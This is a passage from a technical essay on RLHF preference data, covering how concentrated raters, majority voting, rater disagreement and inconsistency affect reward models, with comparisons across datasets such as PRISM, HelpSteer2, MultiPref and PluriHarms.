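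Working faster can also make a person's labels less consistent, which reduces their influence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who either considers a comparison carefully or picks at random to save effort. In that model, paying attention to only half the comparisons halves a person's effective weight per label. A worker who doubles their speed but halves the share of comparisons they consider carefully therefore gives twice as many labels with the same total influence. Rushing increases a worker's influence only if that share falls by a smaller factor than speed rises.

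Some projects pay only for work they accept. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes a year-long project that paid its external annotators this way and its internal ones by the hour. The risk of rejection discourages careless work, but annotators still earn more by getting more conversations accepted.

A few people can do a large share of the labeling even when nobody is paid. For *The Panchromatic Hubble Andromeda Treasury* (2022), 2,757 volunteers searched telescope images for star clusters. The median volunteer made nine classifications, while the 50 most active made at least 1,267 each and half of the total. Activity on social platforms is uneven too, so developers should probably expect a small group to contribute a large share wherever people can choose how much to do.

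### The effective number of raters

A simple way to measure concentration is the effective number of raters:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the first rater's share of all the labels, s₂ is the second's, and so on. The effective number of raters is 200 if 200 people each give the same number of labels, and 1 if one person gives them all.

Suppose a project has 200 raters, of whom 20 give 80% of the labels, split equally, and the other 180 split the rest equally. Each of the 20 gives 4% of the labels, and the squares of their shares add up to 0.032. Each of the other 180 gives about 0.11%, and the squares of their shares add up to about 0.0002. The total is 0.0322, so the effective number of raters is 1/0.0322, or about 31.

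If 20 people gave 80% of the labels, the effective number of raters was at most about 31, and it was lower if those 20 contributed unequally. For example, if one of them gave 20% of the labels and the other 19 shared 60% equally, it would be about 17. The uncertainty over how many raters Anthropic had makes little difference, because the maximum would still be about 31 with 1,000 raters. The same calculation gives at most about 77 for the 324 red-teamers.

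The effective number of raters matters because a small group can differ from the users by chance. Suppose users are evenly split between bullet points and paragraphs, every rater is perfectly consistent, and how much each rater labels is unrelated to the format they prefer. With 200 equally active raters, the share of labels for bullet points has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points around 50%. With an effective number of 31, the standard deviation is 9 points, so a 59 to 41 split would not be unusual. In the earlier example, a 55.9% share was enough for training to put one format in 99% of the answers. Collecting more labels from the same people wouldn't reduce this sampling error.

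But the measure counts people without accounting for their preferences. The 20 prolific raters, a tenth of the total, dominate if they all pick bullet points every time, because bullet points then win even if the other 180 all prefer paragraphs. If the 20 split the way everyone else does, their extra labels don't shift the result toward either format.

### Caps and quotas in later datasets

Developers can limit concentration when they collect labels or correct for it afterwards. Suppose the 200 raters in the example give 100,000 labels, with 4,000 from each prolific rater and about 111 from each of the others. Capping everyone at 111 raises the effective number of raters to 200 but discards 78% of the data. Keeping every label and giving each person the same total weight avoids this loss, but requires a record of who gave which label. Anthropic's public dataset has no such record, according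 to Zhang and colleagues.

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, had no such limit. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that a few "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the data. The website gave points for completed tasks and ranked users on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards, which rewarded volume much as pay per task does. A large part of the points depended on other users' approval, so the system also rewarded writing what they liked.

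For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) spread the work more evenly than Anthropic did, asking each of 1,500 people for six conversations and paying them £9 an hour. Some participants missed the quota, so the researchers also released a balanced subset. This approach takes a lot of recruiting. At PRISM's median of 19 comparisons per person, Anthropic would have needed around 8,500 workers to produce the about 162,000 comparisons in the datasets that Bai and colleagues describe.

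Having each rater contribute equally doesn't make the sample representative, either. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that theirs still skews White, Western and educated, and *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a competing dataset, criticises their dataset, PRISM, for leaning heavily towards Western countries. Raters can also choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers to everyday prompts from each of 21 language models, and on average only 15% of the sets included an answer expressing traditional values. A rater who preferred such an answer would usually have been unable to show it, whatever their share of the labels.

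Zhang and colleagues at Meta paid annotators $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, to build the Community Alignment dataset. The median annotator made 67 comparisons and the average was 65, so a few people could not have supplied most of the labels, as about twenty did in Anthropic's data. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers compare different people's choices on the same question, whereas each prompt in Anthropic's data has only one rater.

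*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA spread the work across more than 6,400 annotators, with three to five judging each pair of answers. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives only averages for the older HelpSteer2 and for MultiPref, another public dataset. Averages can't show concentration, because 200 raters who did equal amounts of work would have the same average as the 200 unequal raters in the example.

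Having many raters also doesn't guarantee that they judge independently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one contractor's annotators often called an answer clearly better, while a second contractor's annotators gave more hedged verdicts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first contractor may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to judge more firmly, though the second contractor's prompts may also have been easier.

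Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes are meant to rank models, but they are also useful for training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that training on Chatbot Arena data substantially raised a model's win rate on a related benchmark. Chiang and colleagues report totals that average 2.7 votes per user, but they don't break the votes down by user.

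3D Arena, a similar site for computer-generated 3D objects, does publish a breakdown of votes per user. Of its 8,096 users, 3.7% cast more than 50 votes each. Given the published brackets, median and total, those 300 or so people could have cast anything from an eighth to nearly two-thirds of the votes. That range is too wide to rule out a few "super voters", though *3D Arena* (2025) takes the 3.7% figure as evidence against them.

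| Dataset | Raters | Labels per rater | How people took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | over 13,500 | mean about 34 quality ratings | unpaid, with points and leaderboards |
| PRISM | 1,500 | median 19 | hourly pay, six conversations each |
| HelpSteer2 | about 1,000 | mean about 75 | recruited through a contractor |
| MultiPref | 189 | mean about 225 | recruited through a crowdwork site |
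| HelpSteer3-Preference | over 6,400 | mean roughly 20 to 30 | specialist pools, three to five people per pair |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | median 67 | hourly pay |
| Chatbot Arena (January 2024) | 90,051 | mean 2.7 | unpaid, open to anyone |
| 3D Arena (May 2025) | 8,096 | median 8, mean 15 | unpaid |

These are all public research datasets, and the evidence about the data behind today's leading assistants is more indirect. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, directly or through contractors. This indicates that the companies still value such labels, but it doesn't show how many each specialist gives. Specialisation could easily increase concentration within a subject, since few people are qualified to judge an answer about a rare disease, for example.

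### Do models learn the habits of individual raters?

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested this on three datasets of language-understanding questions, using BERT, a small language model of the time. In each dataset, a few annotators had written most of the examples. Adding the writer's identity to each example raised BERT's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on the science questions in OpenBookQA, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on the much larger MNLI. On the third dataset, CommonsenseQA, the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

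The model could also identify prolific annotators from their writing alone. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and the model identified that person's questions with an F1 score of 0.8 out of 1 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms).

The researchers then tested the model on questions by annotators whose work was not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on questions by five such annotators was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random sample of the same size. On the other two datasets, it fell in only about half the cases. To check whether some annotators had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved a small part of a prolific annotator's work into the training data. Accuracy on the rest of that person's questions rose by 10 to 20 points on the two smaller datasets, so much of the difficulty had come from the model's unfamiliarity with the annotator. On MNLI, where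 the work was less concentrated among a few annotators, accuracy barely changed.

Those annotators wrote the questions, whereas raters in RLHF mostly choose between answers a model wrote, which leaves fewer personal traces. But Anthropic's workers also wrote the prompts. If one person asks most of the cooking questions and dislikes bullet points, a reward model may learn that recipes shouldn't have them. Because nobody else judged the same prompts, the data wouldn't show that this was one person's taste.

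On the roughly 320 shared comparisons, Bai and colleagues' largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers themselves did, even though it was trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices. This fits the idea that pooling labels cancels some individual noise, but it isn't strong evidence. The model had already gone through an earlier stage of preference training, which may also have helped. With so few comparisons, an agreement rate of 63% has a standard error of nearly three points, and the team suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. Removing one prolific rater's labels, retraining and comparing the scores would measure that person's influence much more directly. Outsiders could do this with PRISM and Community Alignment, which identify their raters by code.

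### Do prolific raters hold stronger views?

When a few people produce most of the labels, their preferences can dominate, but this doesn't show that they feel more strongly or choose more consistently than anyone else. Kilcher and colleagues think the values of OpenAssistant's most engaged users were "likely" over-represented, but did not measure this. Their point would hold even if those users' views were mild, because the more labels someone contributes, the more their preferences count.

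There are good reasons to doubt that the paid raters who label the most also have the strongest preferences. A person may label thousands of answers because they need the money, work fast or have free evenings, and if they rush, their choices may be less consistent than average. Volunteers who label a lot presumably do care about chatbots, though not necessarily about a specific feature of the answers, such as bullet points.

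Ganguli and colleagues adjusted their analysis for prolific workers, and their main results hardly changed. But those results measure how easily people can provoke different models, not whether prolific workers wanted different things. PRISM recorded what its participants care about, but it gave everyone the same quota, so there is little variation in volume to compare with their views. Answering the question would take a dataset with uneven volume, rater identifiers and some measure of how consistent or strong each rater's preferences are. Anthropic's interface let workers mark how strongly they preferred an answer, so the company may have had all three, but outsiders can't check without knowing who gave which label.

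## MultiPref and HelpSteer2: what reward models learn when raters disagree

Anthropic's dataset has only one rater per prompt, but in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 several people judged each pair of answers, and their labels show how strongly each person preferred one answer. The public releases originally gave only a combined label per pair. *Diverging Preferences*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, released the individual labels and studied where they conflict. Each rater labelled a pair once, so nobody could outvote the others on that pair by labelling more.

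MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four raters per pair. Raters could call the answers tied or mark one as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters per pair. Its raters scored each answer separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between the two scores as a slight preference and any larger difference as a significant one.

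A pair counts as diverging if raters preferred opposite answers and at least one of them had a significant preference. If two raters slightly prefer A and two slightly prefer B, the pair doesn't count, but it would if any one of the four rated their choice "significantly better." By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs are diverging. Raters had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

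Overall agreement was low, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

### Why the raters disagreed

Length was the most common cause of disagreement, playing a part in 38% of the diverging pairs examined from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. For example, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words on the factors to consider, and another wrote 53 words saying that it depends on the person. Format, such as the use of bullet points, played a part in 20% of the MultiPref pairs and 32% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

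About a fifth of the disagreements in each dataset came from prompts that people could reasonably read in two ways. One user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a kind of database). One answer introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Other raters disagreed over refusals. When a user asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, one model declined and another called it a fascinating question. Choices between complying and refusing accounted for only about 5% of cases, but in MultiPref another 20% involved two different ways of refusing. Factual errors and garbled text played a part in 14% and 24%. (A pair can have several causes, so the figures add up to more than 100%.)

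*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreements come from personal taste rather than mistakes. The examples make this plausible, but the evidence is the researchers' own reading of the pairs. They developed their categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, and when three of them classified 50 new pairs from each, their agreement was moderate (kappa just under 0.6). Nobody asked the raters for their reasons or had them judge a pair again, so a two-to-two split could reflect stable preferences on each side, or four people who might each choose differently if asked again. Pairs with significant preferences on both sides are better evidence of stable disagreement, since people who can hardly tell two answers apart should seldom call one significantly better.

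### How a majority vote turns three to one into certainty

Developers who collect several labels for a pair commonly keep only the majority's choice. Suppose three raters prefer A and one prefers B. If training uses all four labels, the loss for that pair is

loss = −3·log σ(g) − log σ(−g)

where g is the score gap in favour of A. The loss is smallest when σ(g) = 0.75, which means a gap of 1.10. If training uses only the majority's choice, the loss is −log σ(g), which keeps falling as the gap grows. It is 0.29 at a gap of 1.10, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. No gap is large enough to be the best fit, so the only things holding it back are the other pairs, any penalty on large scores, and the moment when training stops. A unanimous pair produces exactly the same label, and the reward model has no way to learn that one rater in four disagreed.

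Majority voting also widens whatever lead the pooled labels already contain, whether that lead comes from firm raters or numerous ones. In the earlier two-group example, a firm 30% of raters brought A's share of the labels to 55.9%. If three raters drawn at random judge each pair and only the majority's choice is kept, A's share rises to 58.8%. With the same weak penalty as before (τ = 0.05), that increase raises the boost to A's odds from about 114-fold to about 1,200-fold. Where the minority was losing with 37.8% of the labels, majority voting cuts its share to 32.1%.

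Some developers drop contested pairs. HelpSteer2's original release left out the pairs with the most disagreement, which reduced it from 12,000 pairs to about 10,000. Raters on either side of those disagreements had no influence through the excluded pairs, however strongly they felt.

### What the reward models predicted

To see how much the choice of labels matters, the researchers trained one set of reward models on majority labels and another on all the individual labels. Both sets started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. The researchers then tested the models on 500 held-out pairs of responses from each dataset and recorded the probability each model gave to the response it scored higher, which is always at least 50%.

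They also tested whether a model gives smaller score gaps to contested pairs, where raters significantly preferred opposite answers. The measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen other pair. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Training labels | Average confidence when raters agreed | Average confidence when most raters called it a tie | AUROC for spotting contested pairs |
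|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority | 79% | 66% | 0.46 |
| MultiPref, all | 67% | 58% | 0.44 |
| HelpSteer2, majority | 75% | 67% | 0.48 |
| HelpSteer2, all | 72% | 63% | 0.49 |

Keeping every label made the models less confident about all pairs, especially on MultiPref, but they still couldn't pick out the contested ones. This is a little surprising, because a reward model that fitted all the labels perfectly would give two answers equal scores when raters split two to two. The models probably struggled because they had to predict disagreement on new pairs. If longer answers usually win, for example, a model may learn to score a long answer well above a short one, even though some people reliably prefer the short one.

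The researchers also trained models to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores directly. The model trained on majority labels predicted an average difference between two answers of 1.57 points when raters agreed, 0.86 when most of them saw a tie, 1.22 for diverging pairs, and 1.34 for pairs with significant preferences on both sides. *Diverging Preferences* says the models behave similarly on diverging and agreed pairs. That seems slightly too strong for this model, since 1.22 is about halfway between the figures for tied and agreed pairs. Still, 1.34 points is a large gap for answers that people strongly disagree about.

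Larger reward models had the same problem. Skywork-Reward, which has 27 billion parameters, was 84% confident on average where MultiPref's raters agreed and 76% confident where most of them saw a tie.

A language model used in place of human raters also gives decisive verdicts. The researchers gave an AI judge a standard prompt from Chatbot Arena, and it declared a winner on 73% of the MultiPref pairs where raters agreed and on 76% of those where raters had significant preferences in opposite directions. When raters disagreed over whether to comply or refuse, the judge chose the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A developer who trains on such verdicts would replace the judgments of a divided group with the fairly consistent preferences of one judge.

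### Do the stronger preferences win?

These results show that reward models favour one answer when raters disagree, but not which raters' preferences they match. The confidence figures measure how strongly a model favours the answer it ranks higher, whichever answer that is. A model that always matched the raters with significant preferences could get the same figures as one that always matched the raters with slight ones.

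The individual labels could answer the question. Subtracting the pairs where both sides had significant preferences leaves about 28% of MultiPref, or some 2,800 pairs, where only one side felt strongly. In some of these, two raters significantly prefer one answer and two slightly prefer the other, so the vote is tied. A researcher could train a reward model on the rest of the dataset, using only which answer each person chose, then count how often it scores the strongly preferred answer higher in the tied pairs. If strength made no difference, this should happen about half the time.

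The researcher could also use the three-to-one splits to test whether the model sides with the lone dissenter more often when that rater's preference is strong than when it is slight.

When two raters prefer one answer and two prefer the other, their choices cancel out in a standard Bradley–Terry model, however strongly they feel. If the model still favoured the side with stronger feelings, the difference would have to come from other pairs. For example, people who strongly dislike long answers may choose short ones reliably throughout the dataset, while those who slightly prefer long answers choose less consistently. That result would therefore support the idea that intensity matters when it makes people more consistent.

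The test would need to allow for raters' habits, because some use "significantly better" freely and others almost never do. Strong preferences may also be more common for certain kinds of answer, such as longer ones, which the model might favour for other reasons. And a rater may click "significantly better" because they feel sure, even if the outcome barely affects them.

In models that predict HelpSteer2's scores, by contrast, the strength of a rater's preference can directly affect training. Suppose two raters score response A one point above response B, and a third scores B four points above A. Two of the three raters prefer A, but if training uses all three raters' scores, the best fit is the average, which puts B ahead by two-thirds of a point.

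### When most people would accept either answer

Forcing raters to choose can also create a winner when they don't much mind which answer they get. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this by asking 20 people in Malaysia to judge AI answers to 107 prompts on local topics such as religion, language and work. Three people reviewed three answers to each prompt, marked every answer as acceptable or not, and gave a short reason. They could accept all three answers or none.

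For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers each had the approval of two or more of the three raters. Keeping only the most widely accepted answer would discard others that most raters also accepted. For example, on a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted an answer with practical business advice, and two also accepted one about the tension between national identity and office norms.

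The effect on the apparent ranking was large. Majorities accepted answer A on 79 of the 107 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73, but A won 57 prompts, B 36 and C 14, which makes C look unpopular. Some of A's lead is arbitrary, because 44 prompts had no unique winner.

The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If everyone had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. Chua and colleagues argue that the discarded answers reflect coherent cultural or practical viewpoints. The participants' written reasons support this in the examples they give, but the 79% figure does not. Participants who accepted more answers were no less likely to side with the majority, but this is weak evidence of careful judgment because the group accepted most answers.

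The study is still useful for understanding raters with weak preferences. In 225 of the 321 cases (70%) where a person judged a set of three answers, that person accepted more than one. If they had been forced to choose, many of their labels might have recorded a small or passing preference, which a few raters with firmer preferences could outweigh. The yes-or-no ratings don't show how mild the preferences were, because someone can find two answers acceptable and still much prefer one. The researchers also didn't train a reward model, which could in principle give both acceptable answers high scores. The language model would then stop giving the lower-scoring one only if later training pushed it hard towards the highest score.

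### Reward models that predict a range of scores

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one number, so an answer that everybody finds mediocre can get the same score as one that half the raters love and half hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda count result, proposed distributional preference learning as a way to tell these apart. One version of their model predicts an average score μ and a spread s for each answer. The chance that A beats B is then

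P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal distribution. If A's average is one point higher and both answers have a spread of 0.5, A should win 92% of comparisons. With a spread of 2, it should win only 64%. On a single pair, a win rate of 64% could equally well come from a smaller difference in averages, so the model needs comparisons with other answers to learn the spread. A second version of the model divides the range of possible scores into steps and predicts a probability for each.

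To measure how much disagreement the model detects across a dataset, they calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that depends on the answers themselves. A value of 1 would mean that nothing else affects the scores. When they trained the first version on Anthropic's helpfulness labels alone, r² was 0.89, and with the harmlessness labels alone it was 0.77. With both together, it fell to 0.53. The model detected the conflict in the combined labels even though the training data didn't indicate that they came from two sets of instructions.

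They then used the spread to make the reward model more cautious, ranking answers by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores instead of the average. An answer therefore had to look acceptable even on a pessimistic estimate. With the step-based version, harmful answers to trick prompts outscored safe ones 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Predicting a range wasn't enough by itself, because harmful answers outscored safe ones 32% of the time when the same model's average scores were used.

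If the disagreement came from people instead of instructions, this kind of caution would give strong dislikes something like a veto. In the extreme case, 2% of raters who hate an answer could lower its 1st percentile whatever the other 98% think, while raters who love an answer would have no comparable influence. But the model is trained only on choices, so its estimate of a small group's dislike depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

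*Diverging Preferences* proposes a version that also learns from the strength of each preference. It predicts a distribution for the difference between two answers' scores and divides it into bands. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 stands for a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 for a slight preference, and anything beyond 1.5 for a significant one. Training then matches the probability of each band to the share of raters who gave that label. (It also allows for the fact that people tend to score similar answers alike.)

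Suppose A leads by half a point on average. If the spread of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that about 2% of raters will call A significantly better and almost none will call B significantly better. If the spread is 1.5, it predicts 25% for A and 9% for B. Recording only which answer each rater preferred would lose most of this information.

The researchers compared this model with the ordinary ones on the contested pairs. On MultiPref, it raised the AUROC from 0.46 to 0.62. On HelpSteer2, a related model that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5 did best, reaching 0.65, compared with 0.49 for the best ordinary model. Both new models predicted individual raters' choices about as well as the ordinary ones. The earlier method by Siththaranjan and colleagues had lower AUROCs than the new models, 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, and was noticeably worse at predicting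 people's choices.

An AUROC of 0.65 is a modest success, since the model still gets about a third of such comparisons wrong. It can help developers find contested prompts and handle them separately, perhaps by having the system ask what the user meant. Developers can't use it to decide which side should win when the system has to give one answer.

### Training for the group that does worst

Group-aware methods do choose a side. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first sort the labels into groups with similar preferences. Their method alternates between estimating which group each set of labels fits and refitting one reward model per group, until the groups settle. It then trains the language model to maximise

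the minimum, over all groups, of (the group's average reward − τ × KL divergence)

Only the group with the lowest value counts at any moment, so a 10% minority can matter as much as a 90% majority.

To show why this might be necessary, Chakraborty and colleagues set up two groups with different tastes in film reviews. The majority strongly preferred positive reviews and hardly cared about length, while the minority strongly preferred short reviews and didn't mind whether they were positive. After ordinary training on both groups' pooled preferences, the model's reviews were very positive but didn't reflect the minority's preference for short ones.

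The two-group formula suggests that the firm minority should have had some influence here, even though it appears to have lost to a firm majority. If two reviews are equally positive, the majority chooses between them more or less at random, so the minority's labels should tip the score towards the shorter one. In principle, the model could have written reviews that were both short and positive. Perhaps the reward for brevity was too small to affect the later training. The experiment is a warning that a preference can prevail in the labels and still have no visible effect on the final model.

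Comparing groups by their rewards is also difficult because which group looks worst off depends on where each group's scores start. The labels can't determine that starting point, since only differences in score affect a group's predicted choices, so anyone using the method has to set it some other way. Suppose a firm group prefers A by 4 points, a lukewarm group prefers B by 0.5, and there is no KL penalty. The method produces A 11% of the time if each group's less preferred answer counts as zero, but 89% of the time if each group's favourite does. The first rule makes the lukewarm group look worse off because it has little to gain, while the second makes the firm group look worse off because it has a lot to lose.

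In *SharedRep-RLHF*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz acknowledge this ambiguity and assume a restricted form of reward that removes it. They accept the goal of helping the worst-off group, but object that the method learns each group's reward only from that group's labels. The error in the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so if a minority supplies 100 labels out of 10,000, its error will be roughly ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000. A method designed to protect a minority may therefore estimate that minority's preferences poorly. When they repeated the film-review experiment, the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it did about as well as the majority.

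Their alternative uses everyone's labels to learn features that all the groups care about, and each group's own labels only to estimate how much weight that group gives each feature. In a new film-review test with a 1% minority, this raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69. A model trained on the true preferences scored 0.81. In a test on school mathematics problems, the simulated minority wanted answers that teach by asking questions. With a 5% minority, the new method scored 0.29 and the original 0.14. But the original did slightly better at 15% and 20%, which suggests that sharing features helps most when a group has very few labels of its own.

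*APPA* (2026) objects to the goal itself, arguing that focusing only on the worst-performing group wastes useful information from the others. If one group gets low rewards whatever the model does, improvements for the other groups don't count. Its method gives more weight to groups that have done badly so far without ignoring the rest. In its tests, the worst-off group did up to 28% better than with simple averaging, and overall results were usually better than with the minimum rule. The method is also expensive because it needs several reward models, and competing objectives can make training unstable, according to *MPO* (2025). The tests in *APPA* used only multiple-choice questions, so raters could not disagree about length or bullet points.

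## PluriHarms: consistent raters give different answers, and some methods favour them

Telling stable preferences from passing ones requires two judgments of the same thing by the same person, which MultiPref and HelpSteer2 don't have. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgments in PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people scored how harmful various requests to an AI system were. They found considerable inconsistency, and the PluriHarms raters who appeared most consistent judged requests more harmful. A developer who favours consistent raters may therefore also favour harsher judgments of harm.

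### How often the same person gives a different score

To find near-duplicates, the researchers used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, then measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 meaning identical. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody saw exactly the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's scores for the two prompts differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences.

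By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

These figures overstate how inconsistent people are. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the others, the rater scored two different answers to the same question and may have liked one better. The 56% figure apparently comes from a pool of 43,933 pairs, which probably has the same problem, since PRISM participants scored several models' answers to each prompt.

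In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected different scores within four of those pairs. For example, one prompt asks for a story about children tormenting a cat, and its partner asks for a far more graphic version. The appendix shows that raters scored the worse request more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases. The headline figure includes all of these as inconsistencies, although the researchers expected the scores to differ.

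The other three pairs ask for the same thing in different words. On these, people's two scores were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The group's average also fell from 80 to 65 with the rewording, so many people may not have read the two as equivalent. Very different scores from the same person were least common (5%) for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, which nearly everyone scored close to zero.

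The cleanest evidence is a set of 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. One person wrote "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers picked these cases for their large differences, so the cases don't show how common such differences are. Some of the differences may also reflect comparison with other answers rather than inconsistency. A person scoring several answers together may give 10 to the worst and 100 to the best, so the score for a greeting could depend on the greetings next to it.

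### Answers with no opinion behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by possible cause and classed 25, including the greeting, as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no real opinion. Such people often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the pattern of answers.

Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out to them. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem either balanced or evasive. In four cases the rater had probably misread or misunderstood the task. For example, one person gave 47 points once and 1 point another time to a chatbot reply that only repeated the user's question. In the last case, the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled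 view about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

A reward model that allows for noisy raters would treat weak preferences, non-attitudes and misread tasks all as low certainty, but they should be handled differently. Someone who picks answer A in three-quarters of the situations where they see it has a weak preference for A, and training on that is reasonable. If the rater has no real opinion (a non-attitude), there is no preference to learn, and if they misread the task, they need better instructions.

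The sorting relies heavily on the researchers' sense of what people could care about. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes, largely because the researchers decided that nobody could have a real preference about them, although some people do have views on how cheerful a chatbot should be.

### Consistent raters see more harm

For their main result, Ghafouri and colleagues used a measure that covers far more of PluriHarms than seven pairs of prompts. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater, and each theme in which that rater had scored at least five prompts, they calculated

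inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ variance expected in a random set of the same rater's scores

The ratio is near 1 when a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across all prompts, and near 0 when the rater scores everything within a theme alike. Most raters averaged somewhat below 1.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. Across individual raters, the correlation between the inconsistency ratio and the average harm score was −0.65, so one accounts for about 42% of the variation in the other.

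The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, although the abstract presents them as the shift from filtering out inconsistent raters. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent half raises the average by about 6.6 points. Keeping everyone and giving the more consistent half double weight raises it by 2.2.

The researchers also simulated a project with few raters by repeatedly drawing five people for each prompt and recording whether most of them scored it above 50. According to the main text, filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The appendix reports that 17 prompts changed when the draws came only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half, but it doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6%. That figure could be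 17 out of about 91 prompts, or both counts combined, 28 out of about 150. If it combines them, filtering for consistency changed only about 11% of verdicts. Drawing from a random half of the raters would probably change a few verdicts too, but the paper doesn't report that baseline.

Even the lower figure would matter for a safety system, because a model trained only on the more consistent raters would probably learn to treat more requests as harmful and so refuse more of them. Training on all raters could have a smaller effect of the same kind, because the more consistent raters already have more effective weight in the pooled data.

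### Could strict raters only look consistent?

A rater who scores every request between 90 and 100 would pass the 15-point test even if they ignored the prompts, because no two of their scores can differ by 15 points. Some people use the ends of a scale more than others, so passing the test could reflect a scoring habit rather than a stable opinion.

The appendices contain two controls relevant to this objection. The first replaces the fixed 15-point threshold with one based on how much each rater's own scores usually differ. Under a looser definition of similar prompts, the inconsistency rate in PluriHarms fell from 37% to 31% with a threshold of one standard deviation, and to 15% with a threshold of two. The second control is built into the inconsistency ratio, which compares each rater only with themselves. A person who scores everything between 90 and 100, regardless of theme, has equally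 small variance within themes and overall, so their ratio is about 1, which makes them look inconsistent. The objection in its simplest form therefore doesn't explain the 13.2 points or the correlation.

But the top of the scale can distort the ratio in a way that Ghafouri and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose two people each score five harmless requests and five harmful ones, and both give all the harmless requests 0. For the harmful ones, the lenient rater gives 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. The strict rater gives 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100, because the scale doesn't go any higher. Both would give the same scores if asked again. Yet for the harmful theme, the lenient rater's ratio is 0.225 and the strict rater's is 0.007. The strict rater looks about thirty times as consistent only because four of their scores are at the top of the scale.

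A careful rater can look inconsistent for a similar reason. In PluriHarms, one prompt asks which household items people misuse for self-injury and explains that the user wants to avoid the risks. A rater might reasonably score this 10 and a request that encourages self-injury 80, but the difference increases the variance within the self-harm theme. Another rater might score everything on the subject 90 and get a ratio near 0. The first rater also has a lower average, so the correlation may partly reflect a difference between people who judge the details of a request and people who react to its topic. PluriHarms doesn't rule this out either.

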